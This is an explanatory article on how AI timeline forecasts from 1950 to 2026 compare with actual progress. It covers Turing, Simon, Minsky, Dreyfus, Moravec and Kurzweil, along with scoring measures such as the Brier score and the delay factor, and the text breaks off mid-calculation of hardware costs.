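# Overstated and Understated AI Timelines: The Record from 1950 to 2026

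## What an AI timeline claims, and how to tell whether it was wrong

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone, such as beating the best human chess players or doing the work of a software engineer. Forecasters give a single year, a range of years, or a probability that the milestone comes by a certain date. People have made such forecasts since 1950. Many were overstated, meaning they predicted the milestone too early. Since about 2015, many have been understated, with AI reaching the milestone before the forecast date.

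Two descriptions of AI are common in arguments about timelines. One is that today's systems are crude early tools, so machines that work on their own must be far off. The other is that AI is only years away from transforming the economy and perhaps much else. People usually treat these descriptions as opposites, which causes much of the confusion about timelines.

### The Stone Age comparison

The crude-tools description has a Stone Age version, and the clearest documented case dates from February 2018. Axios' *Experts say AI isn't quite fire or the wheel — yet* reports Gary Marcus, a New York University psychology professor who had founded an AI company that Uber bought, as saying that if this were the Stone Age, we would know what wheels are but not how to build them. Only the words about wheels are quoted from Marcus, and the Stone Age framing is the reporter's. Marcus added that wheels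 are much easier to build than AI.

Two later pieces used the Stone Age to make nearly the opposite point, to show how big the coming change is. In *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2024), traced a line from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age" that AI is about to open. Freethink's 2025 essay *AI can dramatically expand human agency* names AI as the best candidate for a technology as basic to production as stone tools once were. That makes three uses in seven years, only one of them about crudeness, which is too few to call the phrase common.

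Other writers have made Marcus's point by comparing AI to other early technologies. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020, according to its text), the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared AI to the airplanes of 1910, which were dangerous, flown by daredevils, and powered by engines unlike any in use now. Wisdom of Crowds' *The Death of the Chatbot* (2026) likens the chat window to the punch cards of early computing. These comparisons are compatible with expecting AI to have large effects. Brooks also expected it to have enormous economic, cultural and geopolitical impact, and the punch-card essay says it will profoundly reshape the economy.

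### How far and how fast

Calling AI "early stage" is a claim about how much work remains. To predict a date, you also need to estimate how fast that work will go, and being at an early stage doesn't determine the pace.

The 2018 Axios article listed holding a conversation among the things AI could not do. Less than five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the same article, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that language software twenty years earlier got one word in three wrong and was unusable, but that by 2018 there was a working Skype translator. At the start of either period, someone could fairly have said "we are at an early stage", but that would not have helped anyone tell whether the advance would take five years or twenty.

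Brooks's flight analogy is a better argument than "it's early". It compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no amount of work on airplanes can achieve because it takes rockets, and rockets run on different principles. If Brooks is right, trend extrapolation (forecasting by extending the past rate of change) fails for human-level AI because the trend tracks progress in the wrong technology. Brooks adds that nobody knows what the right technology looks like, so nobody can estimate how hard it will be.

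But if the difficulty is unknown, Brooks's conclusion of "a long, long time" is as hard to justify as "soon". The analogy doesn't support very long forecasts either, since astronauts landed on the Moon 59 years after 1910. A reader's comment below the essay raises a different problem. There is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, but there may be many useful partial systems between current AI and human-level AI, and researchers could learn something from each one about the next. Those systems would also let the field measure its progress in a way that a single leap doesn't.

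Two people can agree on a number of years and still disagree about whether it is short. Fortune (2025) reported on an interview in which Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, put artificial general intelligence about ten years away. People in Silicon Valley took this as pessimism, and Karpathy replied that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline".

### The parts of a forecast

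A checkable forecast has four parts: an event, a date, a probability, and a test for whether the event has happened. Most public statements about AI lack at least one of them. A famous example is Altman's statement in his essay that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer.

The event is superintelligence, which the essay does not define. The date is loose. Counting from 23 September 2024, two thousand days end in March 2030, three thousand in December 2032, and five thousand in the middle of 2038. The only indication of probability is the word "possible". Because the essay gives no test and explicitly allows for delay, nothing that could happen by 2038 would show the sentence to be false. The claim may still be sincere and reasonable. A version that could be scored would read: "a 60% chance that, by the end of 2032, one AI system outperforms the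 leading human experts on these twenty listed tasks."

The test causes the most trouble because popular milestones have several definitions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, and cites a framework that turns this into a score across ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

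Those two numbers show how a distance and a speed combine into a date. Thirty points in two years is fifteen a year, and at that rate the remaining 43 points would take just under three years, which points to 2028. The forecast is weak because it draws a straight line through two points and assumes that every domain keeps improving, even though the scores behind the total are uneven, with strong results in reading, writing and mathematics and poor ones in speed and long-term memory storage. But a reader can see exactly what it assumes and how it could fail.

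Without an agreed test, people can't settle whether a predicted event has already happened. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* reports that in 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both said AGI had arrived, and it disputes their claim. A forecast of AGI for 2026 would be right by Brockman's standard but wrong by TechRadar's.

Surveys of AI researchers have often asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a more demanding milestone than AGI. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition covers physical work and includes a cost condition that most definitions of AGI leave out. A forecaster can therefore predict AGI in 2030 and HLMI in 2050 without contradiction.

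Autonomy is an AI system's ability to finish a long task without a person steering or correcting it. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a 2026 book excerpt, compares current models to a consultant you can hire only once. Each one reads its predecessor's notes, does a finite amount of work, and is replaced by a fresh one. The excerpt contrasts this with a machine that could join a team indefinitely and do the whole job, and warns that automating 99.9% of a process can be very different in practice from automating all of it.

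The last fraction of accuracy matters so much because mistakes accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. This is a simplification, because real systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it explains how people can watch the same system and come away with opposite impressions. A model that is nearly always right at each step can be useless on its own, and then a small improvement can make it useful quite suddenly.

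### Capability, deployment and effect

"AI will transform medicine by 2030" could mean at least three things: that AI can do a medical task in a test (capability), that people widely use AI for that task (deployment), or that this use shows up in jobs, output or prices (effect). Years can pass between these milestones.

Powered flight is a useful example because its dates are settled. The capability arrived in 1903. Deployment followed over the next two decades, as airplanes began carrying mail and fighting in wars. By Brooks's account, the full effect on warfare came about four decades in. In 1910, one person might have said that the age of flight had arrived and another that it was thirty years off, and both would have had a point. Human pilots stayed on board for the rest of the century, and Brooks expected people to remain involved in running AI for many decades too.

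AI in 2026 shows a similar spread across capability, deployment and effect. On capability, Business Standard's August opinion column *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* accepts that AI can fully automate basic coding and has begun solving mathematics problems that had defeated leading researchers for years. On deployment, the column cites a global workforce survey by PricewaterhouseCoopers in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. On effect, Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global, who saw no financial payoff outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth as of October. A forecaster who in 2023 had promised "AI that transforms work by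 2026" could claim success if judged on capability but would fail if judged on effect.

So a disappointing productivity figure is poor evidence against a forecast about capability, and an excellent test result is poor evidence for a forecast about jobs. Altman made this distinction in a 2024 essay. He suggested that superintelligence might arrive within a few thousand days, but predicted that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think.

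### Scoring a probability

Checking a forecast that gives a single year takes only subtraction, but checking a probability is harder. If someone gives a milestone a 10% chance and it happens, that one case can't show whether the forecast was wrong, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. With many forecasts, a reader can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them happen.

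The usual way to measure the accuracy of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
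| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A forecaster can miss one event badly and still have a very good record. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 10% forecast of something that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. But if each forecaster gives that same probability for ten similar events and only one happens, the 10% forecaster averages 0.09 and the 60% forecaster averages 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

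Calibration alone isn't enough either. Suppose ten out of twenty events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't show which events are more likely, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen, then gives the other ten a 10% chance, and one happens. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, for separating the likely events from the unlikely ones.

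AI forecasts are hard to score this way because there are few big milestones, and they are not independent of each other. If language models improve faster than everyone expected, a forecaster who doubted them will be wrong about coding, mathematics and exams at once, so twenty wrong forecasts may all come from the same mistake about language models.

### Measuring how early or how late

Two simpler measures show the direction and size of a miss. The first, the pace ratio, is the actual speed of progress divided by the forecast speed. If a forecaster expects scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) to rise by 40 points in a year and they rise by 30, the pace ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

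The delay factor is the time a milestone took divided by the time forecast for it. One prediction from 1958 was that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. A machine first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, after 39 years, so the delay factor is 3.9. A delay factor below 1 means the milestone came early. For example, a milestone that was forecast to take eight years but took two has a delay factor of 0.25.

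If progress is steady, the delay factor is the inverse of the pace ratio. A pace ratio of 0.75 gives a delay factor of 1.33, so a milestone forecast for three years away arrives in four. If progress speeds up or stalls, this relationship no longer holds, and a pace ratio from the first year may predict the final delay poorly.

Nobody can calculate the delay factor until the milestone arrives. Before then, we can only calculate a minimum. If a forecast gave five years and eight have passed, the factor is at least 1.6. This skews any count of past forecasts, because for a milestone that AI hasn't reached, every forecast whose date has passed was overstated, and the understated ones, if there are any, can't be identified yet. Until AGI arrives, a list of failed AGI predictions will therefore contain only those that were too early.

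## From 1950 to the early 1990s: the first predictions, their critics and two collapses in funding

Most of the early forecasts concern milestones AI still hasn't reached. But AI has reached the milestones in two of the most famous forecasts, so for those we can calculate the actual delay factor rather than a minimum.

### Turing's fifty years

The older of the two comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time", or by about 2000, a computer with around 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

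Programs did this convincingly only in the 2020s. In Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then had interrogators talk to a person and a program side by side, as in Turing's game. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to adopt a humanlike persona. That is 75 years against a forecast of 50, a delay factor of 1.5. (A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy made headlines for passing in 2014, which would make the factor 1.3, but IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* rejects the claim.)

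The 30% bar was low. In the 2025 experiment, interrogators judged even ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns the user's own keywords into questions, to be human 23% of the time. Turing may have badly underestimated the size of the machine needed. Llama-3.1-405B, which interrogators in the same experiment judged human 56% of the time, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they fill about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. The true gap could be narrower, because a smaller model might also clear 30%.

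*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure, often treated as the pass mark of the test, belonged to a separate prediction. Turing was far more cautious about unrestricted questioning. IEEE Spectrum reports that he said on BBC radio in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, which means 2052 at the earliest. If the 2025 result counts as standing a chance, Turing made one overstated and one understated forecast about nearly the same game within two years.

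### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs that proved theorems in logic, were much bolder. On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In the talk, which he and Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and he made four predictions for the next ten years.

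1. A computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". This is the forecast with the delay factor of 3.9: IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match only in 1997.
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". None had by 1967. The eventual date depends on what counts as important. If the clock stops at the long-unsolved problems that Business Standard credited AI with solving in 2026, the factor is 6.8.
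3. A computer would write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon had already heard from "a competent judge" that a University of Illinois computer was composing interesting counterpoint, so a generous reader could call this true on the day. The prediction didn't say which critics would decide.
4. "Most theories in psychology" would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs. Simon went on treating programs as psychological theories, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein remark that for almost anyone else this is a bold claim.

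Simon admitted that the evidence for these predictions was thin. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints passages in which he warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, a third played decent checkers, and several could handle "the rudiments of chess".

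A year later Simon, Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw had a chess program of their own, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was still needed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus discussed the program in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He wrote that a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves in October 1960.

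### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon went beyond chess and theorems and predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the line to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts and argues that critics exaggerate this prediction. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

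That context doesn't soften the claim much. Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from what it would make sense to use them for "economically". He forecast complete capability within twenty years but only partial deployment, because people can have a comparative advantage at some work even when machines are better at all of it. The capability forecast was wrong. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* quotes another line from 1960, that machines could take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". Simon also expected work in rough physical surroundings to be automated later than the work of scientists and executives, which looks much better in 2026 than the date does.

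I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, made several dated predictions between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 Good thought it "odds on" that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a century, a prediction that remains open until 2059. If it was, Good expected it to take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good guessed that an explosion of machine-driven science would come in 1978. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an ultraintelligent machine, one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By 1970 Good's date was around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the guess made in 1962.

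Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond the reach of machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". "A generation" is vague, but thirty years is a fair reading.

The most extreme quotation attributed to Minsky is also the least trustworthy. In November 1970, Life magazine's Brad Darrach quoted him as predicting, "in from three to eight years", a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky immediately denied the quotation and later called it "made up". Muehlhauser collects good reasons to believe the denial. Darrach described the Stanford robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also misspells Shakey's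 name and calls Turing "Ronald".

Minsky's expectations in 1970 are hard to establish. He later claimed to have shared the view of John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that building an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like that before 1977, or of Minsky repeating it before 1981. The 1967 passage, which is optimistic, is safer evidence of his views.

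| Milestone and year of forecast | Years allowed | Years taken, or passed by 2026 | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fools 30% of interrogators (1950) | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Computer beats the world chess champion (1958) | 10 | 39 | 3.9 |
| Machines can do any human work (1960) | 20 | 66, not reached | at least 3.3 |
| Explosion of machine-driven science (1962) | 16 | 64, not reached | at least 4.0 |
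| AI "substantially solved" (1967) | about 30 | 59, disputed | about 2 or more |
| Ultraintelligent machine (1970) | 24 | 56, not reached | at least 2.3 |

### Why the early successes misled people

Early successes help explain why some of these forecasters, who knew as much about AI as anyone, were so confident. Dreyfus described a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Machine translation is the clearest example. Programmers soon built mechanical dictionaries that converted text word by word, and many people in the field felt that a working system was close. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the field, explained that researchers had solved a large number of problems, but "just the simplest ones", and that the few left were very hard. Counting solved problems would therefore have made a working system seem closer than it was.

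Theorem proving also fell short of predictions. The Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Herbert Gelernter then built a geometry program. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but by 1963 they were not. Gelernter's program had produced a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One reviewer said the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had published it around the year 300.

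A search method that works on a small problem can fail on a larger one because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. To choose a move, a simple game program considers each legal move, each reply, each reply to that, and so on. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, takes 30 legal moves as a plausible average for chess and 7 for checkers, so looking *n* turns ahead means examining 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. At six turns, that is about 729 million sequences for chess and 118,000 for checkers. To look one turn further in the same time, a chess program that examines every sequence needs a computer 30 times faster, or about five doublings of speed. By the time Dreyfus was writing, a checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but this was weak evidence of how soon the same approach would work in chess.

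Programmers can cut the search by discarding unpromising moves, but then the program needs a way to recognize them. For example, it might discard moves that put a piece in danger. Dreyfus pointed out that whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, who is attacking and what else the capture would expose, and some of those judgments depend in turn on which other pieces are in danger. Good players make these judgments without spelling them out. In the 1970s, researchers used complexity theory, the mathematics of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, to show that the difficulty was general. Many key problems in planning, learning and reasoning turned out to be NP-complete or harder, meaning that no known method solves them quickly in every case.

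Early programs also lacked everyday knowledge. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for a 1971 thesis at MIT, could hold an impressive typed conversation about a table of colored blocks because its world contained almost nothing else. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Winograd later said that the famous dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program was never robust even among its blocks. Outside such a world, a program needs a vast number of background facts just to work out which words in a sentence are nouns.

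Many of the founders also believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that the programs that finally mastered chess used techniques with little relevance to other tasks. So even if a program like Deep Blue had won in 1967, as predicted, it wouldn't have meant that general intelligence was close.

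### Dreyfus, Mac Hack and Levy's bet

Dreyfus had most of this diagnosis right in 1965, but he drew a much stronger conclusion from it. He argued that people sense what matters without checking every item, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity, all in ways a digital computer can't copy. On this basis he sorted intelligent activities into four areas. Computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems such as checkers and basic logic. They could make only slight progress on complex formal systems such as chess, and none on ordinary language and other everyday behavior. Dreyfus wrote that current difficulties suggested "that the boundary is near". Significant developments in the last two areas, he argued, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

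Dreyfus also wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and the program won easily. When a newsletter printed the game under the quotation, Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. He was right about the wording. But he had used the weakness of chess programs as part of his evidence for a claim about all digital computers, and that evidence was out of date within two years.

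Papert objected more convincingly that Dreyfus never asked about quantities. The programs of 1965 might have failed because their computers were too small, and a machine with a million times the capacity might do better. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Deep Blue supports Papert's argument, since it was a digital computer with vastly more power than those of the 1960s. Papert was less convincing when he insisted that there was no stagnation. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had a decade before.

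Muehlhauser nevertheless judges Dreyfus's critique "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one running the rule-based programs of the day. On that reading, the argument holds up quite well. Dreyfus took the idea of a different sort of computer from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had imagined a machine in which no single component has a simple, describable job. Modern neural networks are rather like that, because their knowledge is spread across billions of connections, but they run on digital computers. Shannon and Dreyfus correctly thought that the existing approach would fall short, but they were wrong that replacing it would take new kinds of hardware.

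David Levy, a Scottish chess master, made a more careful sceptical forecast. In 1968 he bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. His forecast had a date and a test, and it was about how fast programs would improve rather than whether they could ever win.

### The cuts of 1966 and 1973

Governments paid for most early AI research, so the field lost funding when results disappointed them. Machine translation was the first area affected. According to Dreyfus, five US agencies had spent about $16 million on it over ten years. In 1966 a scientific panel known as ALPAC published a damning report, and American funding for the area dried up.

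In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, and he reported in 1973. Lighthill supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious work meant to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. According to Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI center. The report is therefore poor evidence of what a neutral reviewer would have concluded, although researchers had been making vast promises based on narrow achievements.

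Popular accounts often call 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", when money and faith in the field ran out. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that this winter never happened. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the ACM, the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

Membership figures measure interest, not grants, so they can't show that funding held up. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did put more conditions on its funding after Congress barred it in 1973 from paying for work without direct military relevance. The resulting cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote many of the field's memoirs. But Congress acted out of Vietnam-era worry about military influence on universities, so only some of the cuts were a response to AI's broken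 promises.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The second collapse was broader. By the late 1970s researchers had decided that intelligence requires knowledge, and they tried to give programs the knowledge for one narrow job at a time. To build an expert system, "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists and wrote what they learned as rules. They ran the rules on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, and asked the specialist to correct them. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who pioneered the method, maintained that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional.

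Some of these systems worked. XCON, which began with 480 rules, turned customers' requirements into working configurations for the computer maker DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook's estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Governments also invested in AI. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum, who cofounded three companies in the field, led a campaign to present the project as an economic threat to the United States. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with self-driving military vehicles as a test case, and Britain restored some of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

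In 1984 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, described a worst case for the next five years. Autonomous vehicles would fail to drive, the Fifth Generation project would fail, start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. McDermott said that some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", but he thought it was unlikely. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, the expert-systems industry collapsed soon afterwards, and the Fifth Generation ended in the 1990s short of its original goals. The scenario proved more accurate than many of the period's forecasts.

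XCON worked, so limited capability alone can't explain the collapse. Deployment was at least as big a problem. Companies that bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems and their rules. The most ambitious attempt to overcome the narrow scope of such systems was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1983. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules but has not achieved what he envisioned.

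### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype peaked from 1956 to about 1973, and that many people never believed it. Simon and Newell's paper drew a mocking response, *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, which advised would-be prophets, "Never make negative predictions." A chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at the ten-year forecast. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the director of research at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

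A survey gives some idea of how common scepticism was, which anecdotes like these can't show. In 1972 Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence on when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. No computer had reached that level by 2022, 50 years after the poll, as the largest group had expected. But the survey came after the failure of machine translation, so it may understate how hopeful the field had been around 1960.

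Muehlhauser bases his claim that the extreme forecasts then stopped partly on a collection of 65 published predictions. Only three date from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and all three extrapolated computing power and owed little to the excitement about expert systems. That excitement was mostly about useful products, and senior researchers spent much of the boom warning against it. This evidence fits the claim, but the collection is small and lopsided. Its compilers came from one social circle, and only five of the 65 forecasts are by the earliest AI scientists.

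The optimists were few but prominent. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy founded the three leading American AI laboratories, and all four won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. A funder who consulted the most eminent people in the field in 1965 would have heard mostly from them. In 2016, already knowing how the forecasts had turned out, Muehlhauser guessed that he could well have been persuaded by the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study spent mainly with such experts, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

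## Forecasts based on computing power, from Moravec in 1988 to the present

The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of the few AI forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. Unlike Simon or Minsky, he estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then used the trend in computing costs to predict when a machine that powerful would be cheap enough to use. Other people can check these numbers more easily than a hunch about how hard intelligence is. But the method gives a date for human-level AI only if the right programs are ready by the time the hardware is.

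### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he was trying to make a hopelessly slow computer see in three dimensions. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only ideas. McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought human-level AI needed far more computing power, and tried to estimate how much.

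His best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reckoned that a retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

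10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If brain tissue does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, the whole brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³, a tenth as much.

| When Moravec made the estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine that would match it | Forecast |
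|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with an Apollo-scale budget | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons labs | In about 20 years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

Moravec's early dates depended on a huge project that nobody funded. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested that machines might reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". From 1988 he assumed ordinary prices, and his forecasts became more stable. The 1998 version required ten times the computation at a tenth of the price, but the date hardly changed because the cost of computing had started falling faster.

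Because growth is exponential, these dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the brain estimate. In *Rise of the Robots*, written around 1999, Moravec mentioned a $1,600 laptop that ran at 500 million instructions per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ instructions per second would take about 17.6 doublings. If power per dollar doubles every year, that happens in 2017; if it doubles every two years, it happens in 2034. A tenfold error in the brain estimate adds or removes only 3.3 doublings.

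Moravec also used computing power to explain AI's disappointing past. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, barely insect level on his scale, because researchers had moved to cheaper machines. His argument adds numbers to Papert's reply to Dreyfus. It explains well why robots could hardly see, but it explains less about the troubles of expert systems, which included maintaining thousands of rules by hand.

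In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected the hardware to become cheap. Using similar reasoning but allowing less time, Bostrom (1998) made a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, because he thought computing power was growing "double exponentially", with the doubling time itself shrinking.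 He estimated that the doubling time had fallen from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by 2001.

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, famously predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the "singularity", a rupture in human history caused by runaway technological change, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for 2045. In the early 2030s, the computers built each year would match the computing capacity of all living human brains, and by the mid-2040s they would have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts asks why a billionfold excess should mark the turning point when parity wouldn't, and the book seems to give no good reason.

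Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since scanning tools and databases were improving exponentially. But exponential improvement doesn't give a date unless you know how much of the brain you need to understand, and AI Impacts notes that he never put a number of years on this part of the argument.

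Kurzweil's 2029 date looks better than the reasoning behind it. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of Turing's game in 2025, 20 years after the book. Kurzweil had allowed 24 years, so the delay factor is 0.83. But his standard was more demanding, requiring intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans", and meeting it may still take until 2029. GPT-4.5 also learned from text, whereas Kurzweil's reasoning relied on scanning the brain.

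### Checking the hardware and the predictions

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the AI chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second for each dollar. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit-operations, so $1,000 bought

1.4 × 10¹² × 1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 × 10¹³

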